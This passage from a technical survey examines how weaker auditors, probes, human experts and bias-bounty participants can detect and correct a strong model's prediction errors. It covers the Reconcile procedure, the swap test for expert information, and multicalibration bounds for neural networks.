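Dwork and colleagues build a chain of such problems, each harder than the one before, and add a method for handling a model that sometimes errs on the easier ones. They assume that counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that all connect to each other, is as hard as it appears. Under that assumption, they prove that auditors with a roughly cubic running time can catch any model that does not run for far longer than they do. They therefore argue that auditors should at least have the right to query a model. Few real prediction problems break down as neatly as a board game, so how much this helps in practice is an open question.

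Access to a language model's internal representations seems to help an auditor less than one might expect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On mathematics, a probe on the model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than a probe on another model's activations for the same question. On factual questions, the two kinds of probe performed comparably for two of the three models.

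One reason is that the two models tended to succeed and fail together, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that exactly one model got right, the audited model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and still none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew with depth in the network, as expected if it came from retrieving stored facts. But an auditor can't select these questions in advance, because that requires knowing which model was right. The selection also handicaps the other model's probe, since any sign that the other model will succeed is now a sign that the audited model will fail. The 5% is therefore evidence that activations contain some private information, but it doesn't measure how much an auditor would gain from them.

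Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a similar result by training whole language models to make the prediction. Llama3-70B, trained to predict whether it would answer an exam question correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted more accurately than Llama which ones were correct, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

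A record of past performance helped more than self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on graded answers from eight models. It judged Llama3-70B's answers 2.4 percentage points more accurately than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, and its chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 0.265 higher. Recalibrating Llama's confidences without reordering them would not change the second figure, so the small model must have correctly ranked some answers that Llama's confidence ranked wrongly. Graded answers are the data from which an auditor learns how to use its features, though, and are not themselves a feature of any new question.

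### Networks that predict their own loss

Some networks output both a prediction and an estimate of that prediction's loss. The estimate usually comes from a small added component that uses the activations of the last few layers, which makes the component a weak auditor with access to the network's internal representation.

Gollakota and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, in ordinary classification either the second output of such a network hardly improves on the self-estimate, or the difference between the two supplies a witness and the main output can be improved. An advantage of $\alpha$ guarantees a correction that lowers the squared loss by at least $\alpha^2/4$. The actual improvement is often much larger. For the forecaster who always says 0 or 1, the advantage of 0.04 guarantees a reduction of only 0.0004, but replacing 0 and 1 with 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the squared loss by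 0.04.

In a well-trained network, the second output should therefore add almost nothing. Even when this holds, the main output may still have errors at a blind spot.

Gollakota and colleagues suggest that a second output may still be useful during training. Training adjusts the layers that the two outputs share, and the second output may highlight complicated regions where the main one is miscalibrated. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations of real data and another is trained to distinguish them from the real data. By the end of training, the second network should be unable to do so, but training against it has improved the first. The suggestion is plausible, but they do not test it.

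A second output can also be useful when the main output implies no estimate of its own loss. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, has a second output that predicts how well each outline will overlap with the correct one. An outline is not a probability, so it implies no loss estimate to compare with that prediction.

### What outside information adds

Outside information includes a patient's history, an expert's opinion, and the skin type of the people in photographs that a face-recognition system classifies. Gollakota and colleagues also include representations from a different model, which are a borderline case. If that model uses the same X-ray, its representation is still a function of the X-ray. The representation saves the auditor computation and training data, but an auditor with unlimited amounts of both could do without it. An interview with the patient, by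 contrast, can provide information that isn't in the X-ray.

Let $u$ be a piece of outside information. If the auditor has both $i$ and $u$, the formula for the best possible advantage splits into two parts:

$$E\big[H'(p)^2\,(E[y \mid i] - p)^2\big] + E\big[H'(p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid i,u] \mid i)\big].$$

The first part measures errors that a sufficiently powerful auditor could find from the input alone. It is zero if the model makes the best possible use of its input. The second part measures how much $u$ shifts the true rate among cases with the same input. Better training on the same inputs cannot remove these errors, because the model cannot tell the cases apart.

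Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether a patient with internal bleeding will need urgent treatment. Its inputs divide patients into two types of equal size, and it gives the low-risk type a probability of 0.2 and the high-risk type 0.8. These probabilities exactly match the share of each type that needs urgent treatment. The auditor has none of these inputs, but it has data on who takes blood thinners, and half of each type do. Without the model's predictions, the auditor's best forecast is 0.6 for patients who take them and 0.4 for the rest.

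| | Low risk, no thinners | Low risk, thinners | High risk, no thinners | High risk, thinners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Auditor's own forecast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| True rate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Model's self-estimate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model's expected loss | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The auditor is a much worse forecaster than the model. Its expected squared loss is 0.24 against the model's 0.16, and if both had to answer yes or no, the auditor would be right 60% of the time and the model 80%. But the test that equals +1 for patients on blood thinners and −1 for the others is a witness of size 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the model's prediction for the first group and subtracting 0.1 for the second gives the true rates and lowers the model's expected squared loss to 0.15.

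The auditor can also predict the model's losses. If it knows both the model's prediction and the patient's blood-thinner status, it can forecast the expected losses in the last row. Each differs from the model's self-estimate by 0.06, so the auditor's advantage is 0.06² = 0.0036. The auditor needs both features. Blood thinners raise the expected loss for low-risk patients and lower it by the same amount for high-risk patients, so an auditor that ignored the prediction would forecast 0.16 for everyone and have no advantage.

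The extra feature can help even if it is unreliable. If the auditor's records are wrong at random for a quarter of the patients, the witness shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05 and the possible reduction in squared loss from 0.01 to 0.0025. The auditor needs more past cases to find the witness when the records contain more errors, but the records are useless only if they are no better than a coin toss.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a human expert. The outcome is the sum of a quantity that everyone can observe, one that only the expert can observe, and noise. The expert notices only whether each quantity is positive or negative, and adds some noise to her forecast. An algorithm that uses only the public quantity can be much more accurate than she is, even after the best linear correction of her forecasts, but she still has information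 that it lacks.

### Testing whether an expert adds information

In real data, nobody knows in advance whether an expert is using outside information. Alur and colleagues test for it by finding pairs of cases with identical inputs and swapping the expert's two predictions. If her predictions depend only on the inputs and chance, the swap should raise accuracy as often as it lowers it.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula with nine inputs, to judge how urgently such patients need care. The study treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or return to the hospital after discharge. By this standard the physicians were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would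 have been right 79% of the time. The comparison is rather unfair to the physicians, who admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing those who would have a bad outcome. They caught 99% of those patients, and the rule would have caught only 73%.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair changed the number of errors in only 44. In each of these 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. They had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of them. If the physicians had used only the nine inputs and chance, the probability of a result this lopsided would be less than one in a billion. No algorithm restricted to those inputs could tell the patients in a pair apart, however powerful it was. The physicians, however, could ask about things the score leaves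 out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners.

One weakness of the result is that admission can affect the outcome. An admitted patient is more likely to get an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and that the data include patients who returned after discharge. These facts reduce the problem but probably don't eliminate it.

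Two X-rays are never identical, so the swap test does not work for them directly. In their work on escape rooms and radiologists, Alur and colleagues replace identical inputs with inputs that no model in a chosen class $F$ can usefully tell apart. A group $S$ of inputs is indistinguishable in this sense if, for every model $f$ in $F$,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f, y \mid S)| \le \alpha.$$

The group as a whole may have a high or a low rate of outcome 1, but within it, no model's output says much about which cases are which. After dividing all inputs into such groups, Alur and colleagues check whether the expert's predictions $\hat y$ vary with the outcome inside each one. If they do, a linear regression of the outcome on the expert's predictions has a lower squared loss in that group than any model in $F$, by at least

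$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, \hat y \mid S)^2 - 2\alpha.$$

Apart from the tolerance, this is the familiar gain from a witness. If everyone in the group is given the group's average rate as their prediction, the product of the test $2\hat y - 1$ and the residual averages to twice the covariance. Squaring that average gives the first term.

Alur and colleagues also prove that if some yes-or-no model in $F$ accounted for everything the expert adds, the covariance could not exceed $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. A larger covariance therefore means that $F$ contains no such model. But if $F$ is a small class, the expert may still be applying a better rule to the same data, as the radiologists did.

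For the X-rays, $F$ consisted of the eight leading algorithms, and the researchers formed groups by clustering the algorithms' answers. One group consisted of the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms had diagnosed with a collapsed lung. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not, so each algorithm made 42 errors. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors, so none was much more accurate than the algorithms, but the first radiologist's answers still helped to predict which patients had the condition. When she confirmed the diagnosis, the patient had the condition 79% of the time, and when she rejected it, 49% of the time. Using these rates in place of the group's average of 72% lowers the squared loss from 0.203 to 0.187.

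*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the same emergency patients. Sorting 2,893 of them by identical inputs had produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Using small decision trees as the class $F$ produced only seven, and the physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within them. However, adding the decisions to the forecast lowered the squared loss only from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on the remaining 724 patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians made the same decision for 86% of patients, so their decisions can't convey much about each one.

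The researchers then looked for groups where consulting a physician would help. One policy consulted physicians in only one of the seven groups and admitted or discharged everyone in the other six, which automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. But it also admitted fewer of the patients with bad outcomes, 97.4% compared with 99.7%, which is below the 99% minimum in medical guidelines. Most of the improvement seems to come from the algorithm, because a rule that admits everyone with a score above 2 would admit 97% of patients with bad outcomes and 57% of the others.

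## How can disagreement show which model is wrong?

An auditor that makes its own predictions can use them to look for the strong model's errors. Suppose the strong model gives each person in a large group a 0.7 probability of outcome 1, and the auditor gives each of them 0.9. Once the outcomes are known, the share of the group with outcome 1 can't be close to both numbers, so at least one model was wrong about the group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this observation into a procedure called Reconcile.

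Roth and colleagues were studying predictive multiplicity, in which two models are equally accurate overall but give the same person very different probabilities. A lender might then approve or refuse someone depending on which model it happened to use. They show that this can't persist on a large scale if both sides accept the same outcome data, because the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of the models. Their proof doesn't assume that the models are equally accurate, so it also covers a strong model and a weaker auditor, even if one of them taught the other.

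### The Reconcile procedure

The user first chooses two numbers. Predictions that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ count as a disagreement, and $\alpha$ is the share of cases on which the user will tolerate disagreements. Write $w(x)$ for the weaker model's prediction. Each round of Reconcile has four steps:

1. Find all cases where $|p(x) - w(x)| > \varepsilon$. If they make up less than $\alpha$ of the total, stop.
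2. Split these cases into a part where $p$ is higher and a part where $w$ is higher.
3. In each part, compare the average outcome with each model's average prediction. This gives four gaps, one for each model in each part.
4. Square each gap and multiply it by the part's share of all cases. Take the largest result, and add that gap to that model's predictions throughout that part.

Adding a gap of $\Delta$ to the predictions for a share $\mu$ of cases lowers the squared loss by $\mu\Delta^2$, so step 4 picks the correction that lowers the loss most. Each part acts as a test that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside. The auditor doesn't need a list of suspicious groups, because the two sets of predictions define the groups.

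The split in step 2 is essential. Suppose that in the two-group example, where the strong model predicts 0.7 for everyone, the auditor predicts the true rates of 0.9 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The models disagree about everyone, but both models' predictions average 0.7, which is also the average outcome, so without the split neither model would appear wrong.

### A less accurate auditor

Now suppose the auditor predicts 0.9 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Its mean squared distance from the true rates is 0.045, slightly worse than the strong model's 0.04. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and $\alpha$ be 0.05.

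| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's prediction | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weaker model's prediction | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average outcome | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gain from correcting the strong model | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gain from correcting the weaker model | 0 | 0.045 |

The weaker model's error on group B is the largest, so the first round raises its prediction for that group from 0.2 to 0.5. The models still differ by 0.2 in both groups, and the outcomes now show that the strong model is the less accurate one in each. The next two rounds raise the strong model's prediction for A to 0.9 and lower its prediction for B to 0.5. After three rounds, both models predict the true rates, and the strong model's expected squared loss has fallen from 0.21 to 0.17.

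These corrections required outcome data, because a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong without showing which. The weaker model was right about A, so always trusting the more accurate model would have kept the error there. Both models were wrong about B, and adopting the weaker model's prediction would have moved it from 0.7 to 0.2, further from the truth.

### How many rounds and how much data?

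Suppose the models disagree on a share $\alpha$ of cases. At least one of the two parts then contains a share of $\alpha/2$ or more. Within that part, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one of them is more than $\varepsilon/2$ away from the average outcome. Correcting it lowers its squared loss by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

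Reconcile rounds each correction to a grid with spacing $1/m$, where $m$ is about $2/(\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon)$. The rounding costs at most half of this gain. Squared loss can't fall below zero, so if the models start with average losses $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of rounds $T$ satisfies

$$T \le \frac{16\,(B_1 + B_2)}{\alpha\varepsilon^2} \le \frac{32}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the example above, the tighter bound is 13,600 rounds, but three were enough. The bound assumes every correction is as small as the proof allows, and the first correction in the example was more than a thousand times larger.

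In practice, Reconcile has to estimate the averages from a sample. Roth and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, its results carry over to new cases if the sample size is of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^3\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Estimating the average outcome in a single group of size $\alpha$ already takes about $\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ cases, so Reconcile needs more by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$.

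Neither formula contains the number of parameters in the models or the number of input features. This may seem surprising, because a complicated model usually needs more data to avoid fitting noise. But Reconcile doesn't train the models. In each round, it chooses one of two models, one of two parts and one of $m+1$ corrections, so there are at most $4(m+1)$ possibilities. Someone who had the two original models and a record of these choices could reconstruct the final models without seeing the data. Since the number of rounds is limited, Reconcile can produce at most

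$$\big(4(m+1)\big)^{32/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)+1}$$

different pairs of models. A sample that is large enough to evaluate all of these pairs accurately will work for whichever pair comes out, and the required size grows only with the logarithm of their number. The argument needs fresh data that neither model trained on. Otherwise, a model that had memorized the outcomes would look perfect.

Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable model", which other auditors can later challenge with models of their own. The procedure uses a single set of outcome data to settle these challenges, and adds random noise to its measurements so that challengers can't gradually learn the quirks of the sample. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of challenges, but rises much faster than in ordinary Reconcile as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

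### When both models agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the auditor predicts 0.9 for both groups. It is still exactly right about A, and the strong model is still wrong about both. But the auditor's prediction is now higher than the strong model's for everyone, so Reconcile puts the whole population in one part. The average outcome is 0.7, which matches the strong model's prediction, so Reconcile lowers the auditor's predictions to 0.7 and stops.

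The auditor's overall expected squared loss fell from 0.25 to 0.21, but its prediction for group A is no longer correct. The strong model hasn't changed. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They promise a lower loss only for a model that Reconcile corrects, and Reconcile may never correct the strong one.

Errors can also remain when the two models' predictions are too close together. For example, suppose the auditor predicts 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.15, the models count as agreeing about A, so Reconcile corrects both on B but leaves the strong model at 0.7 for A, where the true rate is 0.9. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the models count as disagreeing about A too, and three rounds bring both to the true rates. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) note in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* that Reconcile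 never changes a prediction in the region where the two models agreed at the start.

Roth and colleagues mention an alternative that would avoid this problem. It groups cases by the pair of predictions they receive, rather than only by which prediction is higher. Cases with 0.7 from the strong model and 0.6 from the auditor would form one group, and their average outcome of 0.9 would show that both models were wrong. The alternative needs about $\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha\varepsilon^4)$ cases, which can be more or fewer than Reconcile needs. It can't help if the auditor gives 0.9 to everyone, because all cases then have the same pair of predictions.

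After Reconcile stops, the models' average predictions for any group that makes up a share $\mu$ of the population differ by at most $\alpha/\mu + \varepsilon$. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this limit is 0.2 for a group that makes up half the population. If the strong model's average error on a group is still larger than the limit, the auditor's average prediction must be off in the same direction.

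The models may still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or giving each person the more favorable prediction, which is practical because there are so few of them. Neither option helps someone for whom both models make confident but wrong predictions.

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical diagnosis models agree most on the cases they usually get right. It also cites an earlier finding that models trained in the same way from different random starting points disagree about as often as they err. An auditor might therefore use disagreement to estimate an error rate without outcome data. The estimate fails when models share their errors. For example, two copies of the strong model that turned every probability of 0.7 into a "yes" would each be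 wrong in 30% of those cases but would never disagree.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines when models trained on separate samples will agree on most inputs from the start. Such agreement would help a lender worried about arbitrary decisions, but it would leave few disagreements for Reconcile to use, whether or not the predictions were right.

### Reconcile in practice

Behzad and colleagues ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five datasets for tasks such as predicting income, reoffending and credit risk. They built pairs of models whose squared losses differed by no more than 0.05 but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. The models in each pair used either different methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbors, or the same method with different training cases or input features.

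Reconcile always finished in one to seven rounds, while the theoretical bounds ranged from 344 to 5,256. The minimum, median and maximum losses fell on every dataset. In nearly all runs, the share of test cases where any two predictions differed by more than 0.2 fell to zero, though smaller differences may have remained.

The data bound also seems far too pessimistic. With these settings and 95% confidence, it requires tens of millions of cases. The smallest dataset had 1,000 borrowers, and Behzad and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset to run the procedure. We can therefore conclude very little about these experiments from the theorem, and the evidence that the corrections carry over comes from the test results.

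Behzad and colleagues also prove that after a poor model and a good one go through Reconcile, their squared losses differ by at most $4\varepsilon + 3\alpha$. With their settings this bound is 0.95, which guarantees almost nothing because squared loss can't exceed 1. They have a similar result for minority groups, but it requires the group to make up at least $\sqrt{4\varepsilon + 3\alpha}$ of the population, which is 97% with the same settings.

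Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, they replaced a model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After Reconcile, the altered model did almost as well on that group as the other model. In another, they combined a set of models by applying Reconcile to them one after another, and gradually replaced the models with random predictors. The combined model kept outperforming a majority vote until no real models were left.

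Reconcile's squared loss was on average 0.032 lower than a majority vote's, though this is probably partly because a vote gives only yes or no, and squared loss heavily penalizes a wrong answer given with certainty. Reconcile was not always the best way to combine models, since a simple average beat it by 0.13 at predicting crime rates, the only task with a continuous outcome. Its final loss also depended on the order of the models, and on the income data it was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

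*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tested a modified version on sets of 25 models and four datasets. It moves the worse model in a pair partly toward the outcomes and partly toward the average of all 25 models, so some of the resulting agreement comes from the move toward the average. The rate of disagreement fell by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed little, from a loss of 0.7% to a gain of 2.6%.

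Haghighat and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from the outcomes of similar cases. This distance fell by only 1% to 5%, and they conclude that removing disagreement doesn't necessarily remove errors that the models share. The example with 0.9 for both groups shows that this conclusion is correct, but the measurement is weak evidence for it. The distance is an absolute loss, which rewards exaggerated predictions, and a majority vote got the best score on all four datasets.

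None of these experiments paired a strong model with a much weaker but competent one. Most of the models had similar accuracy, and the random predictors contained no information.

### Bias bounties

Reconcile can use only the groups that the two models' predictions define. A person may know of a more useful group. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth propose that a company let anyone challenge its model by submitting a group of cases and a model that does better on that group. The idea comes from the rewards that software companies pay for reports of security flaws.

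The second model helps separate errors from noise. Any face-recognition system will do badly on photographs of covered faces, so a poor result on them doesn't show that a particular system is wrong. A participant who submits a better model proves that improvement is possible.

Let $L(p, g)$ be the strong model's average loss on a group $g$ that makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases, and let $L(h, g)$ be the submitted model's average loss on the same group. If the company uses $h$ for members of the group and keeps the old model for everyone else, the overall loss falls by

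$$\mu\,\big[L(p,g) - L(h,g)\big].$$

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a model is optimal, meaning that no other model has a lower expected loss on any input, exactly when no submission could lower the overall loss. They also show that a model is within $\eta$ of optimal relative to a limited collection of submissions exactly when no submission in that collection would lower the overall loss by more than $\eta$. This second result nearly restates the definition, but it shows that a lack of successful submissions is informative only about the groups and models that people were able to try. If each accepted submission lowers the loss by at least $\eta$, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the company can accept at most $1/\eta$ of them.

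In the two-group example, a participant could submit group A together with the auditor that gives 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The expected squared loss on A would fall from 0.13 to 0.09, and the overall loss from 0.21 to 0.19. The company would reject the same auditor for group B, where the auditor's loss is 0.34 and the strong model's is 0.29. The strong model's error on B would remain until someone submitted a better prediction, whereas Reconcile corrects it by measuring the outcomes. Because the participant names the group, the submission for A would work equally well with the auditor that gives 0.9 to everyone, which was no use to Reconcile.

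Whether a submission can beat the strong model depends on the loss. If the company counted only wrong yes-or-no answers, the strong model would answer "yes" for both groups, and no submission for A or B could beat it. "Yes" is the best answer for A, and either answer is wrong half the time for B.

To check submissions, the company keeps a set of outcomes that participants can't see. It tells them only whether it has accepted a submission, which limits how much they can learn about the data. For $U$ submissions, the proof requires

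$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\eta^3}$$

cases. The number of submissions hardly matters, but the size of the improvement matters a great deal. With 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 86 million cases to guarantee that the company accepts an improvement of 0.02 among a thousand submissions, and about 142 million among a million submissions. In their own experiments on US census data, Globus-Harris and colleagues checked submissions with between roughly 4,000 and 39,000 cases, so the guarantee didn't cover improvements that small.

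Because groups overlap, a new submission can undo an earlier improvement. A model that is better for young people overall might do worse on young women than the one the company had accepted for women. For each group already accepted, the full procedure checks whether any earlier version of the model did better, and if so, brings that version back for the group. The census experiments often needed such repairs. Globus-Harris and colleagues also submitted models for 11 demographic groups in two orders. The company's procedure would have accepted different groups each time, but the final error rates were similar.

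An algorithm can also search for submissions. If the models give yes-or-no answers and the challenger is fixed, only the cases where the two models disagree affect the result. The best group includes the cases where the challenger is right and excludes those where the strong model is right, so finding it is an ordinary classification problem. A related method, which searches for the group and the challenger together, stopped finding improvements after two to five rounds on census data from 13 states.

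Under the bounty rules, a novice who understands one group's problem can contribute without being good at the whole task. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary machine learning competitions, where every team tries to build the best overall model. The 2022 work also included a small trial with 83 students in 36 teams, which did not use all of the framework's safeguards.

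The process may end at the optimal model, but it may also end when participants can't find any further improvements. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey of bias bounty programs, therefore overstates the result when it says the framework guarantees convergence to the optimal model. The survey also reports concerns that companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own bounties, and little incentive to act on the results. Twitter's 2021 bounty on its image-cropping algorithm worked quite differently, with written submissions and human judges.

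Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't correct errors that come from unrepresentative data or missing features. The company can check a submission only against the data it has. A doctor who knows that blood thinners change a patient's risk couldn't prove it if the hospital didn't record who takes them.

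## Can training leave weaker models nothing to find?

Reconcile and bias bounties correct a model after training, but training itself might make many of the same corrections. If a small network can detect an error in a large one's predictions, a slightly larger network could contain both and correct the error, so a network with nearly the lowest possible loss should leave few such errors. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, though their theorem excludes some network sizes and assumes near-perfect training. Searching for witnesses during training and removing them has firmer guarantees but can take a great deal of data.

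### Attaching the auditor to the strong model

A network's size is its number of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. Let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the lowest expected squared loss that networks with $n$ nodes can reach, and suppose the strong model has $n$ nodes and a loss within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{OPT}_n$. The auditor can use any test that a network with $k$ nodes can compute from the input and the strong model's prediction.

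The theorem says that for any $k$ and any $\alpha > 0$, all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$ have the following property. Every strong model of that size satisfies

$$\big|E[c\,(y-p)]\big| \le \sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$$

for every test $c$ available to the auditor.

To prove it, suppose that some test has an average product of $\beta$ with the residual. Replacing $p$ with $p + \beta c$ then lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$, as with any witness. A single network can compute the corrected prediction, using $n$ nodes for $p$, $k$ nodes for $c$ and two more to keep the result between 0 and 1. Its loss can't be lower than $\mathrm{OPT}_{n+k+2}$, so

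$$\beta^2 \le \varepsilon + \mathrm{OPT}_n - \mathrm{OPT}_{n+k+2}.$$

A large witness is therefore possible only if training ended with a loss well above that of the best network of size $n$, or if $k+2$ extra nodes would lower the best possible loss considerably. A size is *unlucky* if those extra nodes would lower the best possible loss by more than $\alpha$.

There can't be many unlucky sizes, because the best possible loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as networks grow and never falls below zero. With $k = 100$, the reductions in this loss between successive sizes in the sequence 0, 102, 204 and so on add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha$ reductions can exceed $\alpha$. The same is true of the sequence 1, 103, 205 and so on. Together, 102 such sequences include every size, so there are at most $102/\alpha$ unlucky sizes.

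The proof needs only a larger class that contains the corrected model, so it works for decision trees as well. It also covers small networks that read the strong model's activations, because the nodes that produce those activations are already part of the combined network. It doesn't cover an auditor with outside information, such as a hospital that knows which patients take blood thinners.

The theorem also implies that a successful audit is evidence of incomplete training. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and an auditor with $k$ nodes finds a witness of size 0.2, then the strong model's loss is at least $0.2^2 - 0.01 = 0.03$ above the best for its size, unless that size is unlucky.

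However, the strong model doesn't have to be accurate to pass. If no network with $n+k+2$ nodes can do noticeably better than a constant prediction, the best constant satisfies the theorem, even if a much larger network could predict every outcome.

### What could a loss predictor still gain?

Gollakota and colleagues' theorem bounds a loss predictor's advantage by twice the size of the matching witness. Combining the two theorems gives a bound of $2\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. The limit of $k$ nodes applies to the whole test, $(f(\phi) - H(p))\,H'(p)$, not just the loss predictor $f$. The test contains products, which these networks can only approximate, so a limit of 100 nodes allows a loss predictor of well under 100 nodes.

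With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the theorem allows up to 10,200 unlucky sizes, and the bound on the advantage is 0.2 even if training is perfect. That bound is nearly useless, because under squared loss no loss predictor's advantage can exceed 0.0625 if the strong model is calibrated. The advantage can't be larger than the self-estimate's mean squared error, which in this case is the average of $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ and is at most 0.0625. Lowering the bound to 0.02 requires an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, which allows about a million unlucky sizes.

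Much of this weakness comes from combining the theorems, and a more direct argument avoids it. Let $\delta = f(\phi) - H(p)$ and $c = \delta H'(p)$, as before, and add $c$ itself to the strong model's prediction. Since $H'(p)$ is between −1 and 1, the squared loss falls by

$$2E[c\,(y-p)] - E[c^2] \ge 2E[\delta H'(p)(y-p)] - E[\delta^2],$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the loss predictor's advantage. An advantage of 0.01 therefore implies a correction that lowers the squared loss by at least 0.01. If $k$ nodes can compute the test, the combined network has $n+k+2$ nodes, so at sizes that aren't unlucky the advantage is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$.

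| $\alpha$, with $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ | Unlucky sizes, at most | Largest witness | Advantage from the two theorems | Advantage from the direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 102,000 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1,020,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

In the two-group example, the loss predictor's advantage was 0.0064. Ruling out that advantage with the two theorems together requires allowing about ten million unlucky sizes, while the direct argument requires allowing about 16,000.

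Most classifiers minimize log loss instead of squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues extend their theorem to other proper losses under some mild conditions. For log loss with $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, their formula allows about 7,000 unlucky sizes and limits witnesses to about 0.07.

### How much do unlucky sizes matter?

The limit on unlucky sizes is about four times higher than it needs to be. A network with one node can predict the overall rate for everyone, which gives a squared loss of at most 0.25. The reductions in loss from that size onward therefore add up to at most 0.25, so at most 2,551 sizes can be unlucky in the first row of the table.

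Błasiok and colleagues suggest treating a network's size as partly random. If a developer picked one of a million sizes at random, the chance of picking one of 10,200 unlucky ones would be about 1%. But with an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, every size in that range could be unlucky. A better reason for optimism is that developers tend to stop adding nodes when it no longer helps much. At an unlucky size, adding about a hundred nodes would lower the best possible loss by more than $\alpha$. That is hard to imagine for a network with millions of nodes unless $\alpha$ is tiny.

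Unlucky sizes can be consecutive. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for juntas, functions that use only a few of their inputs. A junta's size is the number of inputs it uses. Suppose 1,001 voters each toss a fair coin to choose between two candidates. A model that sees 990 of the ballots can predict the winner about 97% of the time, while an auditor that sees only the other 11 is right about 53% of the time. But the product of the majority among those 11 ballots and the model's residual averages about 0.034, however the model uses its ballots. Every smaller model also leaves at least 11 ballots unread, so all sizes from 0 to 990 fail. For a witness this large, the junta version of the theorem allows at most about 9,900 failures.

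In general, the junta bound is the best possible up to a constant factor, but this doesn't prove the same for networks. Each node in a network can take any number of inputs, so two nodes are enough to count all 1,001 ballots and determine the winner. The example implies only that a better theorem for networks would have to use more than their ability to absorb a correction.

A penalty on size removes the exceptions altogether. Instead of fixing $n$, choose the size and the network together to minimize

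$$E[(y-p)^2] + \frac{\alpha\, n}{k+2}.$$

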